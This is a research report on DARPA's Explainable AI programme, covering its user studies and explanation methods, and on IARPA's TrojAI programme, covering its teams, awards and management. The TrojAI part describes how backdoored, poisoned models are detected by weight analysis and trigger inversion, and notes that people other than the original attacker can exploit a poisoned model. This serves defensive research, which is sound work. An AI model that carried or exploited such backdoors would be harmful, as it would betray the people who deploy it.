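The design can separate effects that a simple comparison of "explained" and "unexplained" would mix together. Comparing saliency alone with neither explanation shows the effect of saliency by itself, and comparing both explanations with rewards alone shows what saliency adds for someone who already has the reward explanation. If the second difference is smaller, the two explanations may contain much of the same information, or the combination may be too much to take in. The team found that none of the four conditions was clearly best.

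Every version used the same AI, so a difference between groups could not come from one AI playing better than another. For the same reason, the comparison could not show whether the team had given up playing strength to make the AI explainable. Testing that would have required NRL's control condition, with a different AI.

### How the plan changed

At the proposers' day in August 2016, Gunning asked bidders to avoid "unique, tailored problems for each research project" and suggested choosing problems that could grow into an open, international competition. During the first phase, NRL would work with the teams to define the common problems for the second. It would then supply the data, participants, ethics approvals and analysis. It would also run existing AI systems with a basic interface to give every team the same baseline.

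Even this plan was less strict than NIST's blind testing for TrojAI. Each system would have stayed on its developers' computers, and the evaluator would have used it through a web page. DARPA told bidders they would not hand over software "over the fence" for the evaluator to run alone.

The plan was still in place in DARPA's November 2017 update. By then the agency had a list of candidate problems, including visual question answering, activity recognition in video, StarCraft II and a driving simulator. Teams were to demonstrate their systems "against common problems" in the second phase, which DARPA called Comparative Evaluations.

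Gunning and Aha's 2019 article renames the second phase Government Evaluations and drops the phrase about common problems from the schedule. Under the new wording, the system developers and the evaluator would select the challenge problems together. Several teams could still have shared a problem, so the article alone does not show what DARPA had decided.

Gunning and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it "quickly became clear" that exploring many approaches across a wide range of problems would be more valuable than using a common set. The teams designed and carried out their own user studies in both the first and second phases. Before a study could go ahead, a local ethics board reviewed it, and a Defense Department office then reviewed the board's findings.

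NRL's job changed accordingly, and for the final year Vorm's team developed an "explanation scoring system" to assess each study's design numerically. The evaluators looked at the task, the explanations and their interface, the choice of users, the hypothesis, and the plans for collecting and analysing data. A high score meant that a study could produce a sound answer, not that the answer was favourable or that the team's explanations were better than another team's.

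### What DARPA gave up, and what it gained

Each team could still test whether its explanations helped by comparing users who received them with users who did not. But the teams could not use these results to rank themselves against one another, because if one team's explanations raised scores by ten points and another's by five, the difference might have come from the explanations, the tasks, the participants or the scoring.

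According to Turek's summary of the studies, explanations improve performance only when the task is hard enough for people to need them. A team with an easy task could therefore have found no benefit from a good explanation. Giving every team the same problems would not have removed this risk, but it would have been the same for all of them.

DARPA also missed a chance to measure the trade-off between accuracy and explainability on which it had based the programme. Common tests could have supplied measured results for its "notional" chart of that trade-off, but the chart is still labelled "notional" in the slides Turek prepared after the user studies. The programme had produced many explanation methods, but a developer choosing between them could not look up how much each one reduced accuracy.

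The new arrangement also made the evaluations less independent. IHMC itself advised that the people who built a system should not judge how good its explanations are, but developers now chose the task, recruited the participants and analysed the results. NRL's scores were a check on poor design, but they gave less protection against a team choosing, in good faith, the task on which its system looked best.

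The participants may also have differed from the users DARPA had in mind. In 2016 it planned to recruit people with average expertise in the problem area and none in AI. About 12,700 people took part in the studies, and about 10,800 of them (85%) did so unsupervised, for instance on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Crowd workers are suitable for questions about everyday photographs, but they are a less convincing substitute for intelligence analysts or drone operators.

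Some members of the programme, including Burnett of the Oregon State team, thought the field needed better ways to compare explanations. In *Position*, Dodge and Burnett argued that satisfaction ratings work for one explanation or a few, but that evaluating large numbers requires better methods for judging goodness. Assessors can apply a goodness checklist without recruiting new users for every explanation, which would have suited a programme with eleven teams and no common task.

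There was still a good case for separate studies. Druce and colleagues concluded from the programme that explanations must be closely tailored to their setting. A common problem would have required some teams to rebuild their systems around a task that did not suit their approach, and a poor result would then have been weak evidence against the approach. Druce's team also found that many AI agents that seemed to perform well were extremely brittle and poorly suited to explanation. If NRL had chosen a game in which only brittle agents did well, it could have spent a year testing explanations of behaviour that made little sense.

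PARC's task, for example, would have been hard to share. In its experiments, users decided which of two AI-controlled drones was better for delivering supplies in the mountains. *Explaining autonomous drones*, PARC's report on the project, discusses the difficulties that such complex problems create for users, machine learning and the studies. A test simple enough for all the teams would probably have left out the combination of terrain, risk and mission goals that PARC was trying to explain.

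These arguments count against a single test for all teams, but less against comparisons among a few teams. By 2019 Berkeley, SRI, Raytheon BBN and Rutgers all had visual question answering among their test problems, and Berkeley, Charles River and Oregon State were using StarCraft II or planned to. NRL could have given the four question-answering teams the same pictures, questions and pool of participants, while PARC continued to work with drones.

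## What did the Explainable AI teams produce, and did explanations help users?

The developer teams produced new explanation methods, software to run them and many user studies. In those studies, explanations helped mainly when the task was difficult and the AI was wrong. They made little difference on easy tasks, and some users did worse with them because there was too much to take in.

### Findings across the programme

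According to Turek's summary of the user studies, explanations were more helpful when the AI was incorrect, and especially in edge cases, the unusual situations that a system is most likely to handle badly. This is to be expected, because an odd reason for a wrong recommendation may prompt an analyst to check it, while the reasons for a correct one make no difference if the analyst would have accepted it anyway.

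Users also preferred systems that explained their decisions over those that didn't, but this doesn't prove that they understood the systems. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes a study on matching conference papers to reviewers, in which popular explanation methods made users more confident, which is an improvement only if they are also right more often.

The programme tested its explanations on people. Researchers often describe a method as explainable without doing this, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans*.

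Turek also found that the effort of interpreting an explanation can hurt performance, and that the measures can change over time, so users' ratings after one session may not predict their views after longer use. Berkeley's team let users give a self-driving system rules in words, and the system changed its behaviour accordingly. Turek credits this advice with safer driving and with significantly more trust than explanations alone produced, although DARPA had treated users' ability to correct a system as extra credit. But the programme's goal was better-placed trust, and more trust does not necessarily mean that users trust a system when they should.

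Some of the clearest gains came when developers used explanations to improve a system, with no end user involved. Berkeley's Guided Zoom finds the part of a picture that supports each of an image classifier's first guesses, then compares it with the evidence the classifier relied on in training. With one standard network, this removed between 11% and 15% of the errors, raising accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on a set of bird pictures, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft.

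Carnegie Mellon built a tool for examining poisoned classifiers, the subject of IARPA's TrojAI programme. The tool alters images until the classifier makes mistakes, and a person looks for a pattern in the results that could be the trigger, then tests it. According to Turek, a person with this tool outperformed the automated detectors of September 2020. The team also found that an attacker does not need the exact trigger, so people other than the original attacker could exploit a poisoned model. Turek suggested that automated systems do the first sorting and people make the final decision, which TrojAI's rules did not allow.

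### Predicting a game-playing agent

The programme funded Oregon State's studies, which show in more detail how an explanation can help and hinder the same person. *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, summarises the series and names DARPA as the funder.

The first study, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), had 124 participants from the university. The researchers excluded computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course, but 97 participants had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours. A commercial game such as StarCraft II offers about 10²⁶ possible actions, and different players notice different ones, so the team built a small game. In it, the AI, or agent, controls a tank surrounded by four quadrants and must attack one of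 them. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses them for damage to itself or its friends.

An ordinary agent of this kind learns one number for each action, *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimates the total future score from taking action *a* in situation *s*. The number does not reveal why one action is better than another. Oregon State trained six networks instead, one for each type of reward or penalty, such as damage to an enemy fort or the destruction of a friendly one. The agent adds up their estimates and picks the action with the highest total:

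*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *Q*<sub>*c*</sub>(*s*, *a*), summed over the reward types *c*

The reward explanation shows each *Q*<sub>*c*</sub> as a bar, so users see the exact numbers the agent adds together. For the saliency explanation, the software changes one property of an object, for instance from friend to enemy, and measures how much the estimate changes. The more the estimate changes, the brighter the object appears on the map.

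Participants went through 14 decision points in a two-hour session. At each one they saw the game, predicted what the agent would attack, and then saw its choice with whatever explanation their group received. Because the explanation came after the prediction, it could help only with later tasks. At the end, they described in writing how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

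People who saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (*p* = 0.005). When the team analysed the two explanations separately, the reward bars had a significant effect (*p* = 0.012) but the saliency maps did not (*p* = 0.086).

People also learned different things from the two explanations. Eight participants noticed that the agent predicted penalties for hitting its own side even when it was attacking an enemy, and all eight had seen the reward bars. This was a real flaw that came from training, when the agent sometimes moved at random and hit friendly units. Its estimates still included those accidents after the random moves had stopped. Saliency maps seem to have been better for noticing that the agent changed its behaviour when it was close to death. Of the 15 people who mentioned this, ten had seen the maps.

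The prediction results were much less encouraging. Participants chose among four quadrants, so guessing would be right 25% of the time, and at some decision points no group did better than that. At the fourth decision, 77% of participants were wrong because they expected the agent to attack a nearly destroyed tank that was threatening a friend. At four other points, the explanations seemed unnecessary because at least 75% of the participants who received none predicted correctly.

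At three points, participants with both explanations did worst and those with none did best. One participant without explanations correctly picked the enemy with the lowest health, while some with both explanations tried to weigh everything they had seen. A single decision could involve up to 24 bars, one for each of six reward types in each of four quadrants, plus any saliency maps. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. No group's predictions improved over the session.

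Participants could thus describe the agent better, but they did not become reliably better at predicting what it would do. They may have needed more practice, and Anderson and colleagues list the small number of decisions and the time limits among the study's weaknesses. The scoring may also have been too crude, since a count of right and wrong answers treats a near miss the same as a complete misunderstanding. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues later warned that traditional ways of scoring predictions can mislead, and tried an alternative measure, "Loss in Value", with 69 participants.

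### Learning to use an explanation

The Oregon State team suspected that users could not form a coherent picture of the agent because it lacked a coherent model of the game. It had learned to estimate the value of each action but not to predict what would happen next. For a new game made with the StarCraft II editor, the researchers built an agent that predicts the consequences of its actions and searches a tree of possible futures. The explanation let users explore this tree.

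In a study of 22 students, the 11 who could see the tree made 48 statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations, while the 11 whose agent could not look ahead made 20. Ten people in the first group made at least one such statement, compared with five in the second. The study was small, and it measured how often people used the explanations, not how well they understood the agent.

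The team then noticed that participants also had to work out how to study an AI, so it adapted the after-action review, which the US Army developed in the 1970s as a structured way to learn from an exercise. In Oregon State's seven-step version, users say what they think should happen at a decision, watch what happens, describe why it happened and write down what they have learned.

In the final study, Dodge and colleagues asked participants to find ten flaws in the agent's reasoning. Everyone received the same explanations, but only some received the review procedure. People who followed the procedure filed an average of 13.2 problem reports, compared with 6.3 for the others. They also found significantly more of the flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct. The improvement therefore came from how people used the explanations. This is probably the most useful result in the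 series, and it suggests that some of the programme's disappointing results may reflect users' lack of training more than poor explanations.

PARC's drone experiments called for a similar judgement. Users had to choose between two drones, so they needed to understand what each one was good at, and an explanation of a single move would have been of limited use. Gunning and Aha describe how PARC organised this knowledge in what it called "K-models", which arrange what an agent knows about its task in levels, with long-range actions at the top and actions with only local effects at the bottom. The choice of a route might belong near the top, for example, and a turn to avoid a ridge near the bottom. PARC used the levels to guide the training and testing of its agents. In principle, a user could then learn that a drone plans well but flies badly close to the ground, which is more helpful for choosing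 than a general rating of trust.

### Teaching by example at Rutgers

Rutgers studied a more basic problem, people's tendency to assume that an AI sees what they see. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) call this "belief projection" in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*. Both researchers on the Rutgers award co-wrote the paper, and Turek presents Bayesian teaching as one of the programme's new techniques.

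The formula for choosing the examples aims to lead a learner to whatever the AI concluded, right or wrong:

*P*(examples | AI's label, image) ∝ *f*(AI's label | image, examples)

The function *f* models the learner by giving the probability that someone who has seen the examples would put the AI's label on the image. The higher this probability, the more likely the method is to choose those examples. The same calculation applied to pixels produces a saliency map. For the learner, Rutgers used a modified version of ResNet-50, the same network it was trying to explain, because ResNet-50 matches human labels well, though it is a fairly simple model of a person.

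In the experiment, participants saw a photograph and two categories and had to predict which category the AI had chosen. One photograph showed a barn that the AI had classified as a flagpole. People with the full explanation saw two example pictures from each category, with the influential areas marked. The experiment had 631 participants in 15 conditions, and the AI was wrong on two-thirds of the pictures.

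| | Predicted the AI's correct answers | Predicted the AI's mistakes | All predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who always expects the AI to be right | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Participants with no explanation | 85.3% | 32.5% | 49.8% |
| Participants with the full explanation | 78.9% | 44.0% | 55.0% |

The explanations made people better at spotting mistakes and slightly worse at recognising correct answers. Yang and colleagues call the loss minor and emphasise the overall improvement of about five percentage points.

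That improvement depends on the unusually high number of mistakes the AI made in the test. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, and people's success on each kind of picture had stayed the same, those without explanations would have predicted it correctly about 80% of the time and those with explanations about 75%. On these figures, explanations raise the overall score only if the AI is wrong more than about 36% of the time. They could still be worthwhile with a better AI, since missing an error is often worse than checking a correct answer. But the study does not support the broader claim that explanations make people better at predicting AI systems in ordinary use.

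Examples can teach people to distinguish two breeds of terrier they couldn't tell apart before, while saliency maps are more useful for familiar categories, because the viewer can tell when the AI is relying on the wrong part of the image. Rutgers also worked with GE Healthcare on chest images of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, a common battlefield injury. With examples to guide them, radiologists predicted the algorithm's answers more accurately than they identified the condition. They had learned something about the algorithm beyond what they knew of the disease, and people testing a medical system need that kind of knowledge.

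### Two methods that came before the programme

Raytheon BBN's question-answering system relied on two methods that its university partners had developed before the XAI programme's work began. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Virginia Tech released Grad-CAM in October 2016, before DARPA's deadline for proposals. MIT researchers released network dissection in April 2017, a month before the programme's work began. The MIT paper's acknowledgements list the National Science Foundation, a Defense Department fellowship, Toyota, Google and others, but not the XAI programme. DARPA paid for the team to build on these methods.

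Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, wanted to know whether single units in an image network correspond to things people have words for. A unit is an artificial neuron that responds to some pattern wherever it occurs in a picture. The method has four steps:

1. Collect pictures in which people have marked where each of more than a thousand concepts appears, from colours and textures to objects.
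2. Find the places in these pictures where a unit responds most strongly, using the top 0.5% of its responses.
3. Compare these places with the marked area for each concept, dividing the area they share by the total area they cover together.
4. Label the unit with its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04.

The threshold is low. Two regions of 100 pixels each would pass if they had only eight pixels in common.

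Even so, the labels were not arbitrary. Bau and colleagues mixed the signals of 256 units without losing information or making the network worse at classifying pictures. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%, but it should have stayed about the same if any combination of signals were as meaningful as a single unit. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last of the five layers tested, compared with 91% of labels that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic ones.

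A later critique, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), points out that only a small fraction of units pass the threshold even in the most interpretable network, and that only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. A match also does not prove that the network uses the unit as its label suggests. This is a serious problem for Raytheon BBN's bicycle explanation, because a unit may respond to wheels in every bicycle picture and still have no influence on the answer.

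Researchers can test for influence by switching units off. *GAN Dissection* (2018) did this with a network that generates pictures of churches and their surroundings. As the researchers removed more of the units responsible for trees, the trees gradually disappeared and the buildings remained. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) extended the approach to cover both image classifiers and generators. A label that has passed such a test is much better evidence for an explanation than one based on overlap alone.

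*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) instead shows which parts of a picture led to a particular answer. It uses the last layer of the network that still keeps track of where things are in the picture. This layer contains many feature maps, each showing where some pattern occurs. The method calculates how much a small change at each point in a map would raise or lower the score for the chosen answer, and uses the average as that map's weight. It then adds the weighted maps together and keeps only the positive values, which produces a coarse heat map. The network needs no changes or retraining.

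In an example of visual question answering, which was Raytheon BBN's task, Selvaraju and colleagues asked a network the colour of a fire hydrant with a red body and a yellow cap. The heat map for the answer "red" covered the lower part of the hydrant, and the map for "yellow" covered the cap.

The user studies found modest benefits. In one, 43 crowd workers saw visualisations of pictures that contained two kinds of object and had to say which kind was highlighted. They were right 61% of the time when Grad-CAM was added to an older method and 44% of the time with the older method alone, while guessing would give 50%. In another, 54 workers compared the reliability of a stronger and a weaker network on pictures that both had classified correctly. They rated the stronger network 1.27 on average with Grad-CAM and 1.00 without, on a scale where 2 meant that it was clearly more reliable.

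Selvaraju and colleagues also checked the heat maps by covering parts of each picture and measuring how the network's score changed. The rank correlation between the heat maps and the score changes was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement. This was better than the competing methods but still rather low.

Grad-CAM was more convincing as a way for developers to find faults. The researchers trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses using pictures from a search engine, and it was right 82% of the time on new pictures. The heat maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, so the network had learned to use gender. After the team added pictures of female doctors and male nurses, without increasing the total, accuracy rose to 90%.

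### Should anyone explain a black box?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks much of this effort is misdirected when the stakes are high. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should use models that people can understand in the first place. She mainly objects to training a second model to explain the first. A second model that matched the first perfectly would make the first unnecessary. Otherwise, some of its explanations are wrong, and users cannot tell which ones.

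A second model can also match the first model's predictions while relying on different factors. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simpler model of COMPAS in which race was a factor, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race. The simpler model could then have predicted COMPAS's scores fairly well while misrepresenting how COMPAS calculated them.

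Rudin also objects that saliency maps show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In her example, the map explaining why a picture might show a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the map explaining why it might show a flute. Selvaraju and colleagues, who developed Grad-CAM, had claimed that their maps did distinguish between classes, but their study with crowd workers used pictures that contained both objects. Rudin's picture contains no flute, so the method has nothing sensible to highlight. A different test by Selvaraju and colleagues did give methods credit for rejecting absent objects. Grad-CAM scored 71% against 60% for a rival, so failures like the one Rudin describes could still be common.

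Rudin also criticised the XAI programme directly. She reproduced DARPA's "notional" chart of the trade-off between accuracy and explainability as an example of "blind belief" in a myth, and objected that its axes had no units. When she worked to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Understanding the results helped her team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm would have. In criminal justice, she found that a three-rule model using only age and past crimes was as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information.

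Gunning and Aha do not cite this paper in their 2019 account, and they still describe an apparent trade-off. The best answer available to them is that interpretable models were one of DARPA's three strategies. Their early examples include Bayesian rule lists, a method Rudin had helped to develop. DARPA was therefore funding some of what she recommended, although it put more teams on deep networks.

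The programme's choice of problems is also a partial defence. Rudin's strongest evidence comes from records with meaningful entries, such as a person's age or the history of a cable. Most XAI teams worked with pictures, video, games or simulated vehicles, where the raw data are pixels and sensor readings. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, though she believes developers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy. Her criticism of the chart is harder to answer, and Guided Zoom's results give it some support, because work on explanation made a network more accurate in that case.

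Her objection to unfaithful explanations applies fully to Texas A&M's approach of training a simple model to imitate a deep one. It hardly applies to Oregon State's reward bars, which display the numbers the agent uses to choose its next move. Yet people who saw those bars still often failed to predict that move, and some did worse than people who had seen no explanation. An interpretable model would face the same difficulty, because a faithful account of a decision can still contain more than a person can use in eight minutes.

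## Who won awards in TrojAI, and how did IARPA manage them?

TrojAI had four prime contractors: the chip designer ARM, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Peraton Labs and SRI International. None of the four was a university, but most of the researchers worked at universities that partnered with them. IARPA and the U.S. Army Research Office chose the teams through the 2019 call, which planned for two years of joint work. In 2022 IARPA added a second phase, and the four primes worked until December 2024.

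### The four teams

IARPA's November 2024 programme sheet, *TrojAI*, lists the prime performers but not their partners. The partners in this table come from the final report, where Reese and colleagues group 33 performer authors by team.

| Prime | Kind of organisation | Partners | Authors from the prime | Authors from partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARM | Company that designs computer chips | University of California, San Diego (UCSD); University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) | 1 | 8 |
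| ICSI | Non-profit research institute in Berkeley, California | None listed | 2 | 0 |
| Peraton Labs (formerly Perspecta Labs) | Research arm of a defence contractor | Purdue University; University of Massachusetts; Indiana University Bloomington | 1 | 10 |
| SRI International | Non-profit research institute | Boston University; Stony Brook University | 3 | 8 |

Other records support some of these pairings. Boston University's October 2022 announcement, *IARPA TrojAI Phase 2*, reports that the university's team won a place in the second phase with SRI and Stony Brook. Researchers from the three institutions had already worked together. Panagiota Kiourti and Wenchao Li of Boston University wrote a 2021 paper on defending trojaned models with Susmit Jha of SRI, and Chao Chen of Stony Brook was publishing with Jha by 2022. The final report also labels one detection method "Perspecta-IUB", which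 links Indiana University Bloomington to Perspecta, Peraton's predecessor. The author pages are the only evidence for ARM's two partners, and for Purdue and Massachusetts under Peraton.

Perspecta Labs and Peraton Labs are the same TrojAI performer. Perspecta, a government contractor, announced the TrojAI award to Perspecta Labs, its research arm, on 24 September 2020. Peraton, another government contractor, bought Perspecta in 2021, and the laboratory was renamed Peraton Labs. Peraton Labs' *machine learning*, a page of company news, still carries the Perspecta announcement. SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, an article based on an interview with Reese, wrongly expands SRI to "Strategic Resources Inc."

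The author pages probably leave out some partners. *TrojanedCM* (Hussain, Rabin and Alipour, 2023) presents a collection of trojaned language models for computer code and acknowledges IARPA contract W911NF20C0038. The final report lists the paper among the programme's publications, but Hussain, Rabin and Alipour are not among the report's authors. *TOP* (Huster and Ekwedike, 2021), which describes one of Perspecta's detectors, acknowledges a different contract, W911NF20C0034, so Hussain and colleagues were probably working with one of the other three primes.

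### What each team worked on

The teams built two main kinds of detector. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to search for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour.

ARM's university partners looked for trojans in networks' weights. At UCSD, Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, examined only a network's final layer. They compared the weights for each possible answer, because those for the answer an attacker wants tend to stand out. At UMBC, Hossain and Oates (2022), in *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization*, extracted features from the weights of many kinds of networks and trained a classifier on them. Neither method needs the model's original training data, which TrojAI withheld from the teams.

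Purdue and Massachusetts concentrated on trigger inversion, starting with image classifiers and later adapting their methods to text, object detection and large language models. Peraton's team also covered weight analysis, through its joint method with Indiana. SRI's team worked on both kinds of detector.

The author pages list only two people from ICSI, Ben Erichson and Michael Mahoney. ICSI probably also drew on the University of California, Berkeley, since the programme's publications include two Berkeley technical reports from 2021 on backdoored networks. Much of ICSI's work was more basic. Mahoney is an author on at least 14 of the 79 publications that the final report lists from 2021 to 2023, and only one of those 14 has a title that refers to anything malicious in a model. The others cover subjects such as recurrent networks, uncertainty estimates and shrinking a network by removing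 parts of it. The 2019 call had allowed for supporting research, and a better theory of ordinary networks could help someone recognise an abnormal one, but most of these papers don't offer anything close to a working detector.

### University researchers without a university prime

Of the 33 performer authors, 26 (79%) were at universities. Boston had seven, UCSD and Indiana six each, Purdue three, UMBC two, and Massachusetts and Stony Brook one each. The other seven were at the four primes, with three at SRI, two at ICSI, and one each at ARM and Peraton.

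This count covers only people who helped write the final report, so it leaves out many who worked on the programme earlier. Huster, Ekwedike and Hossain, for example, are missing, although each wrote a paper that the report lists. The primes' staff may therefore have been larger than the count suggests, particularly at Peraton. It also doesn't show how the primes divided the money. Even so, two of the primes had only one author each: Casey Battaglino at ARM, alongside eight university researchers, and Rauf Izmailov at Peraton, alongside ten. Raytheon BBN's team in the XAI programme was similar, with one senior researcher from the company and four from universities.

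Universities could have applied as prime contractors, since the call was open to them, non-profits and companies of any size, but the work may have favoured other organisations. Teams had to package their software so that testers could run it without help, and could submit a new version as often as once a week. A university group can do this, but it is closer to a software company's routine than to a doctoral student's. The U.S. Army Research Office also asked applicants how they would manage the project and whether they had extensive experience of government contracts, which a defence contractor could answer easily.

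### How IARPA and the Army chose the teams

The Army Research Office planned to pick the best concept papers by 10 June 2019, ten days after the deadline. It would then review full proposals, with up to 20 pages of technical material, and notify the winners around 1 September. Work did not officially begin until 2020, and Perspecta's announcement came more than a year after the planned notification date.

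A panel of government scientists reviewed the proposals. Scientific and technical merit counted most, and the researchers' qualifications and the realism of the budget counted less, with equal weight. Under the review rules, the panel would judge each proposal on its own merits and not against others in the same area. But under another part of the call, the choice of awardees depended on how well their contributions fitted together. Both rules could be followed if the panel rated the proposals separately and officials then chose a set from the good ones. A strong proposal could then still lose because another applicant had offered much the same thing.

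Some of the larger teams may have formed because invited applicants exchanged concept papers. Peraton's team is the most likely example, because its university partners still look like distinct groups in the final report, with separate sections for "Purdue-UMass performers" and "Indiana University Bloomington performers". But the researchers may also have known one another before the call, as people in a small field often do.

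At least two awards were procurement contracts, judging by the acknowledgements in *TOP* and *TrojanedCM*, although the call described the work as basic research and also allowed grants. Both contract numbers start with the same six characters as the number of the Army's call, which fits the plan for the Army to handle the awards for IARPA.

### One performer team or four competitors?

IARPA wanted the awardees to work as a single team. Under its call, they would share a Slack workspace and mailing list, whose records IARPA intended to publish after the programme. Every team would see every test result as soon as it was ready, and all the teams would move to the next stage together. After a kick-off meeting, they would hold two-day workshops every six months, once a year near Washington and once a year alongside a major machine-learning conference. The programme manager would also visit each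 performer up to twice a year.

IARPA had told awardees in its call that they were "not competing against each other", but a public leaderboard hosted by NIST gave them a different incentive. Anyone could see how the performers' detectors compared. Reese and colleagues describe the result as "a competitive but transparent research environment". In September 2023, ExecutiveGov's *NIST IARPA Host Challenge to Detect Trojan Attacks Against AI Systems* presented TrojAI as a competition open to anyone who could build a detector.

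Some of the cooperation survived. The performers all worked with the same published sets of models, and the four teams contributed jointly to the technical chapters of the final report. But none of the 79 publications from 2021 to 2023 is clearly by members of two primes' teams. The list shortens long author lists, so it may hide a few such papers, but papers that cross institutions within a team, such as those by SRI and Boston, are easy to spot. In their own analysis, the test teams later combined detectors from different performers and found that these combinations did better than those built from one team's detectors. If the performers had worked as a single team, they might have been expected to try this themselves.

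Even without joint papers, the teams could have learned a good deal from one another's presentations and published code. Ecosyste.ms' *trinity-trojai*, an entry in an index of public software, shows that SRI opened a repository for its TrojAI code in January 2021 under the permissive MIT licence, in line with the call. SRI last updated it in July 2021, more than three years before the team finished. SRI may have released later code elsewhere, but this repository does not match the call's plan for rapid and continuous public releases.

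The leaderboard made the paid teams' relative standing public, and it was also supposed to attract researchers from outside the programme. In IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), Reese invited them to test their own methods on TrojAI's models. Researchers elsewhere did use the data, but according to the final report, IARPA "had hoped to engage with the research community more than was achieved".

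### From Alstott to Reese

The performers dealt with two government offices. Jeff Alstott was the programme manager at IARPA when the call came out, and Cliff Wang was his counterpart at the Army Research Office. According to Aspen Security Forum's *Jeff Alstott*, Alstott had a Cambridge doctorate on complex networks, and his work at IARPA covered artificial intelligence, methods of analysis, biosecurity, and science and technology forecasting. In December 2020, IARPA's *Our Program Managers* listed him with two programmes besides TrojAI, FOCUS, on forecasting, and DIVA, on video analysis.

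Alstott later worked on technology at the White House, for the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. By April 2025 he was the founding director of a centre for technology and security policy at RAND, a research organisation, according to SCAI's *Jeff Alstott* (2025), a biography from a Singapore conference on AI.

Kristopher Reese was in charge of TrojAI by February 2024, when IARPA quoted him as its manager. He was already at the agency in October 2023, when IARPA's fact sheet *SoURCE CODE* (2023) named him as manager of a programme that aims to identify groups of software developers from the code they write. The handover at TrojAI took place between December 2020 and February 2024, so it is unclear from these dates who was in charge when IARPA extended the programme in 2022.

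The change of manager does not seem to explain the shift from cooperation to competition, because the first test round has June 2020 in its name, when Alstott was still in charge. Reese and colleagues also describe the public leaderboard as part of the effort to involve outside researchers from the start. Alstott's programme therefore seems to have had both rules for working as a single team and a leaderboard for competitors.

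### The second phase

TrojAI was due to end in 2022 after two years, but IARPA added a second phase. In that phase, the teams were to detect trojans in more kinds of AI and learn to remove them without harming the model's ordinary performance.

The first phase already covered more than images. In 2021 the tests included language models that judged the sentiment of a text, picked out names or answered questions. From mid-2022 they included object detection, software that screens PDF files for malware, agents that learn by trial and error, and systems that look for hackers' commands in network traffic. A round on large language models followed in April 2024. A team that had started with image classifiers therefore had to rebuild much of its method several times. IARPA did not bring in new prime contractors to lead work on the new subjects.

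The case for removing trojans was partly economic, because a large model takes a lot of money and computing power to train, and its owner may not want to discard one that a detector has flagged. Reese and colleagues also cite work by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and others that found evidence that removal could be practical and could avoid some of the difficulties of perfect detection. If a repair works on any suspect model, the owner doesn't need to know for certain that the model contains a trojan.

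The tests did not cover removal until late. Reese and colleagues trace removal to the 2022 extension, but they also write that its importance became clear towards the end of the programme, and the removal rounds they name date from June and October 2024. The first of these was about six months before the performers finished their work. The teams were studying removal before these common tests. In 2023, Indiana researchers published a method for suppressing backdoors, and a Stony Brook group published one for cleaning a model with unlabelled data.

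All four primes appear to have continued from the first phase into the second. There is evidence of each team's involvement before 2022: Perspecta's award announcement, SRI's code, ICSI's papers and the UCSD paper from ARM's team. IARPA's 2024 article describes the second phase as continued work with its "primary performers" and names the same four. SIGNAL Media calls them "the final teams", which could mean that another awardee had dropped out earlier.

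IARPA probably extended at least one of the original contracts instead of writing a new one. In November 2023, more than a year after the second phase began, Hussain and colleagues acknowledged a contract with a number from the 2020 fiscal year. Boston's team described itself as "selected" for the new phase, so continuation was not automatic. But if IARPA chose only among existing performers, the 2019 competition effectively determined who would lead TrojAI's work on large language models. In the call, IARPA had planned mainly for AI that classifies images, audio or text, and mentioned question-answering and game playing only as possible later stages.

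The performers finished in December 2024. The test teams were still analysing the results, and Reese told SIGNAL Media that they would complete a report early in 2025 and that it might or might not become public. IARPA's final report is dated 23 January 2026.

### What the awards were worth

The call gave no dollar figure for the programme or for a typical award. Under its terms, the size of each award depended on the proposed work and the money available. IARPA's programme sheet and its 2024 article name the four primes but don't give the value of their awards. DARPA's yearly budget justifications to Congress give at least a total for the XAI programme. TrojAI has no equivalent public total because the government publishes only an overall figure for the national intelligence budget.

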